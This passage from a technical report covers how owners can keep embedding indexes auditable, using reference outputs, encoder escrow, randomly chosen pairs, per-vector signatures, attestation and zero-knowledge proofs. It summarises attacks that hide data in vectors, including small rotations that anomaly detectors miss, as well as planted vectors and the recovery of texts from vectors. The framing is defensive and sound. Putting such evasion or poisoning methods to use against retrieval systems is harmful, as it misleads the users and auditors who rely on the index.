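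Amjith and colleagues measured vectors inside a language model, and none of these studies tested an encoder built for search. The studies also leave open whether a new encoder trained to imitate stored vectors could inherit a hidden trait from the old one. The theorem suggests that it could if both encoders started from the same weights, so a company that replaces a retired encoder this way should record which base model each one used.

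## Records that keep an index auditable

An index owner can prevent many of these problems by saving the right records while the encoder still runs. Most of these records are small compared with the index, but nobody can recreate them once the encoder is unavailable.

### The least an auditor needs

| Audit question | Least material the auditor needs | What happens with less |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance | Reference outputs from the claimed encoder, and the configuration that produced them | The auditor can rule encoders out but can't confirm one |
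| Fidelity | Source items, and a computation the auditor can repeat | Small alterations look like ordinary differences between encoders |
| Undisclosed content | Source items or, failing that, labels or pairs for a random sample | Clusters have no names, and a failed search proves little |
| Planted signals | A trusted baseline, ideally a copy of the vectors from before anyone could have altered them | The auditor has to guess what honest vectors look like |

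Reference outputs are texts stored with vectors known to have come from a particular encoder. An owner can create them by embedding the same hundred public sentences every time someone builds an index. If the sentences' vectors in an index match the reference outputs to within rounding noise, the same encoder and settings almost certainly produced both. The owner could still have used another encoder for the rest of the index, so the auditor should also check that, for example, a sentence about mortgages is near documents about mortgages.

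A copy of the original vectors is a much better baseline for detecting planted signals than a sample of similar vectors. In *VectorSmuggle*, Wanger (2026) hid data in embeddings by adding noise, rescaling, shifting or rotating them, then trained two standard anomaly detectors on a separate batch of clean vectors. The detectors reached an AUC of at least 0.85 when noise, rescaling or shifts lowered the cosine similarity to the original below 0.95. They did no better than chance on small rotations, because rotating all the vectors together preserves the similarities between them. Rotations that carried more data were easier to detect, with an AUC of about 0.92 for a payload of 256 bytes.

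Comparing each vector with its original would reveal even a small rotation. If a full copy takes too much space, the owner can give an outside party a 32-byte hash of each vector, or 32 megabytes for a million vectors. The hashes would show which vectors had changed, but not how.

### Settings, codebooks and queries

A model's name is not enough to reproduce its vectors. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis recommend a signed list that includes the exact model revision, the tokeniser (which splits text into tokens), the truncation length, the pooling method (how the encoder combines its token vectors into one vector for the whole text) and whether the software scaled the vectors to length 1. They also recommend recording the software and compiler versions. The list should also include batch size, because their 8-bit encoder reproduced its vectors exactly with the original batches but not with larger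 ones.

Zhao and colleagues also record the prompt, the end-of-text token and the padding side. Padding adds blank tokens to short texts so that every text in a batch has the same length. Some encoders use the last token's vector to represent the whole text. If the software adds the blanks at the end and reads the last position, short texts get the vector of a blank. Zhao and colleagues check for such mistakes by confirming that padding doesn't change a text's vector and that each document retrieves itself.

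For a compressed index, the owner should also save the quantisation codebook. An outside party should hold a copy of the codebook, or at least its hash, so that the auditor doesn't have to trust a codebook supplied by a suspect.

Logged queries are easy to overlook, but the auditor needs their vectors to calculate how much damage a small alteration could do and to scan for hubs designed to match real searches. If the log also has the text of each query, every entry pairs a query's text with its vector. These pairs are particularly valuable when the encoder processes queries and documents differently, because the auditor can't learn how it treated queries from document pairs alone.

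### Putting the encoder in escrow

Escrow means depositing the encoder with an independent party, which releases it or runs it for an auditor under agreed conditions. An escrowed encoder is the most useful record an owner can keep, because it lets the auditor recompute every vector whose source item survives and compare it with the stored one. An owner who wants to keep the weights secret can have the escrow agent do the comparison and report only the results.

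Storage is rarely an obstacle to keeping a copy of the encoder. At 16 bits per parameter, the three gtr-t5 encoders take up 0.2 to 9.6 gigabytes. A million uncompressed vectors with 3,072 coordinates take up 12.3 gigabytes, so an encoder can easily be smaller than the index it produced.

Recomputing the vectors is also practical. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis used a laptop GPU to embed 57,638 financial documents with MiniLM in 106 seconds and 5,000 with the larger BGE-M3 in 462 seconds. At those rates, a million documents would take about half an hour with MiniLM and 26 hours with BGE-M3.

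The escrow agent should run the deposited copy and reproduce a few hundred stored vectors before the owner shuts down the original. This would catch a silent loading error like the one in the vibration audit. The deposit should include the tokeniser, the loading script and the software environment as well as the weights.

Customers of an embedding API can't deposit an encoder they never had. They can save pairs, however.

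### Who should choose the pairs

Each surviving text and its stored vector form a pair. These pairs are enough to train a probe or fit a map to another encoder, but they can't test fidelity, because comparing a stored vector with itself always gives a match. Testing fidelity requires running the encoder again on the source items and saving the results separately.

Timing matters as well. If the publisher knows which items an auditor will check, it can leave those alone and alter the rest. A sound procedure has three steps:

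1. The publisher finishes the index and gives an outside party a hash of the whole file, which fixes its contents.
2. The outside party picks items at random.
3. The outside party runs the encoder on those items and keeps the texts with the new vectors.

If an auditor checks 3,000 of these pairs years later and they all match the index to within rounding error, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 0.1% of the vectors were wrong when the publisher finalized the file. If the publisher had chosen the 3,000 items, they could all match even if a tenth of the index was wrong.

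The random sample would probably miss a handful of planted vectors. If an index of a million vectors contains 50 planted ones, a sample of 3,000 pairs has only a 14% chance of including at least one. The hash of the whole file can be used to detect any later change, however small, but it cannot detect vectors that were already wrong in step 1.

Retained pairs of texts and vectors need protection because they could help an attacker. ALGEN recovered the general content of texts from their vectors with only 1,000 pairs. An owner who publishes pairs to make an index auditable may expose the texts that the other vectors encode.

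### How many pairs a map needs

An auditor can make an index searchable again by using retained pairs to fit a map from a new encoder. Without the old encoder, the auditor can still train the map directly if the source texts are available, although *Drift-Adapter* says that losing the encoder rules out training its map this way. If the texts are gone too, the auditor has to rely on pairs saved beforehand.

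In *Drift-Adapter*'s main experiment on training size, a map trained on 5,000 pairs reached over 97% of the target recall. Recall levelled off at about 99% of the target by 16,000 pairs, and training on 16,000 pairs took about a minute on a data-centre GPU.

These percentages are unlikely to hold in general. *Drift-Adapter* counts a result as correct if it is in the new encoder's top ten. A map that imitated the old encoder perfectly would return the old encoder's top ten, and Caspari and colleagues found that two encoders' lists usually share fewer than seven documents. A score of 99% would require the old and new encoders to agree almost completely. The levelling-off is more credible, because Maystre and colleagues also saw little improvement beyond about 10,000 pairs.

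Zhao and colleagues instead measured how often a search found passages that people had judged relevant. A rotation fitted on 10,000 random pairs kept between 6% and 98% of the new encoder's recall, depending on the two encoders, with a median of 60%. The 6% came from searching a MiniLM index with e5-base queries. A map that could also stretch and shift the space kept 64% for the same two encoders, so an auditor should try several kinds of map and compare them on pairs kept out of training.

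Zhao and colleagues judge a map by whether it beats the old encoder, which is the right test for a company deciding whether to upgrade, but an auditor who has lost the old encoder can't fall back on it. With passages indexed by MiniLM and queries encoded by bge-base, searches using the best map returned about 56% of the relevant passages in the top ten results. That is enough to find leads, but a search that finds nothing would be weak evidence that the index doesn't contain the material the auditor is looking for.

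The pairs should cover every subject in the index. *Drift-Adapter* used artificial data in which the new encoder's vectors differed from the old ones in a simple way for half the categories and a complicated way for the rest. A single map reached 85% of the target recall, while separate maps for the two halves averaged 94%. A random sample may contain too few pairs from a rare subject, so the owner should save extra pairs for small clusters. The owner should keep these extra pairs separate from the random sample, or they will bias the fidelity estimate.

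Collections with several kinds of media may need more pairs. Byun (2026), in *Multi-modal Knowledge Preserving Adapter for Embedding Backward Compatibility*, trained one map for images, text, scanned documents and video on 558,000 pairs. Training used only saved vectors and took one to two hours on eight data-centre graphics processors. Smaller sets may also work. Byun's method is more elaborate than a rotation because it adds a cycle-consistency objective, as vec2vec does, and penalises changes in the distances and angles between vectors.

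A reasonable target for a text index is 20,000 pairs. At 3,072 coordinates each, the vectors take up about 246 megabytes, so there is little reason to save fewer unless the texts are sensitive.

### Signing each vector

A digital signature lets anyone with the signer's public key check that a record hasn't changed since it was signed. Wanger proposes a protocol called VectorPin that signs each vector separately. The signed record contains a hash of the vector, a hash of the source text and the name of the model. A checker can therefore distinguish an altered vector from a changed text, a different model name or a forged signature.

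Signatures require little storage or computation. VectorPin uses 64-byte Ed25519 signatures and 32-byte SHA-256 hashes, so one signature and two hashes add 128 bytes to each vector. That is about 1% of the size of an uncompressed vector with 3,072 coordinates, or a third of the size of a 384-byte product-quantised vector. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis describe the computation needed to check signatures as negligible compared with recomputing vectors.

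Any change to a vector, including ordinary compression by the database, invalidates its signature, so the owner has to keep the uncompressed vectors or sign the compressed codes as well.

A valid signature doesn't show that a vector was computed correctly. Wanger acknowledges that someone who steals the private key, or signs a malicious vector when it first enters the database, can defeat the protocol. Signatures don't catch honest mistakes either. If the vectors labelled "LIGO" in the vibration study had been signed, every signature would have been valid, even though an untrained network had probably produced the vectors.

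Feretzakis and Papaspyridis combined signatures with version numbers, a public log and a rule that several editors must approve changes to existing text. These checks rejected all 12 structural attacks they tried on updates to a small offline device. The device also rejected a vector that was far from its text, but only because it could run the encoder on the text and compare the result with the vector.

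### Attested computation in secure hardware

Some processors can run a program in a trusted execution environment, an isolated area that the computer's owner can't easily inspect or alter. In a step called attestation, the processor hashes the loaded program and signs a statement containing the hash. If the statement also covers the weights, the input text and the resulting vector, an auditor can check that the program computed that vector from that text using those weights.

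*Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (Wang, 2025) lists three drawbacks of this approach: proprietary hardware, limited memory, and attacks that extract secrets through side channels such as timing. The paper does not measure the approach's overhead. Memory should be less of a problem for an encoder of a few gigabytes than for the 680-gigabyte language model that Wang studies.

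Attestation is stronger than a signature because the signer can't attach a model's name to an arbitrary vector. But the auditor has to trust the manufacturer, and a faulty program also gets a valid statement. In the vibration case, a statement that covered the script and the checkpoint file would still have passed, because the fault occurred while the script was loading the file. A hash of the weights in memory would have revealed the problem.

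### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a calculation is correct without revealing its secret inputs, which here are the encoder's weights. The provider publishes a commitment, a hash that ties it to one set of weights. It then releases a proof with each output, and anyone can check the proof against the commitment without trusting a hardware manufacturer.

The cost is enormous at present. Wang adapted DeepSeek-V3, a language model with 671 billion parameters, and measured the cost of proving separate steps for an input of 24 tokens on one workstation:

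| Step | Time to create the proof | Time to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Looking up the tokens' vectors | 1.3 hours | 0.34 seconds |
| Normalising them | 2.8 hours | 0.34 seconds |
| Softmax (a step in weighing tokens against one another) | 11.0 hours | 0.36 seconds |
| One matrix multiplication | 56.7 hours | 0.32 seconds |

Each proof was 32–36 kilobytes. The times are for single steps, and Wang did not prove a complete run of the model. The multiplication used 3.7 million weights, about 0.0005% of the total.

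Most of the 56.7 hours went on proofs about the weights, which the provider can reuse for other inputs. Once those are done, the multiplication would take about 2.6 hours for each new text. Repeating this one step for a million short passages would take about 290 years on the same workstation, though an encoder is far smaller than DeepSeek-V3. Wang expects a version for graphics processors to be several orders of magnitude faster, but has not built one. For now, a provider could prove at most a few vectors that an outside party picked at random.

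The proofs also require a different version of the model. Wang converted all the calculations to integers, which increased the model's size from 680 gigabytes to 2.5 terabytes and meant approximating some very rare values. If an owner built an index with an ordinary encoder and later proved the outputs of an integer version, the vectors would differ slightly, so the auditor would again need a tolerance, which an attacker could exploit. The owner can avoid this by building the index with the integer version from the start.

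A proof shows that the weights behind the commitment produced the vector, but not that those weights belong to the advertised encoder or that the encoder has no hidden faults. In the vibration case, a commitment to the trained weights would have exposed the loading error, because nobody could have produced a valid proof for a vector computed with random weights. If the commitment had been made to the random weights instead, the proof would have been valid despite the error.

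None of these three methods reveals undisclosed content, since the vector of an undisclosed medical record can have a valid signature, attestation and proof. The provider also cannot create the attestation or proof once it no longer has the encoder.

### What official guidance asks for

OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used security guidance, lists embedding weaknesses among the ten main risks for applications built on language models. Its entry, *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses*, warns that flaws in how software generates, stores or retrieves vectors can let someone insert harmful content, manipulate a model's answers or reach sensitive information. The number LLM08 comes from the 2025 list, and Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* reports that the 2026 edition kept all ten categories but reordered eight.

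According to Feretzakis and Papaspyridis, the OWASP entry recommends regular audits of a knowledge base's integrity but doesn't specify how to tie a stored vector to its text. Wanger surveyed seven database products, including Pinecone, Qdrant and the FAISS library, and found none with a built-in check of vector integrity or provenance. The survey didn't cover checks that operators can add themselves. A company buying an index should therefore ask for the settings, independently computed pairs and an escrow agreement in the contract, while the seller can still run the encoder.
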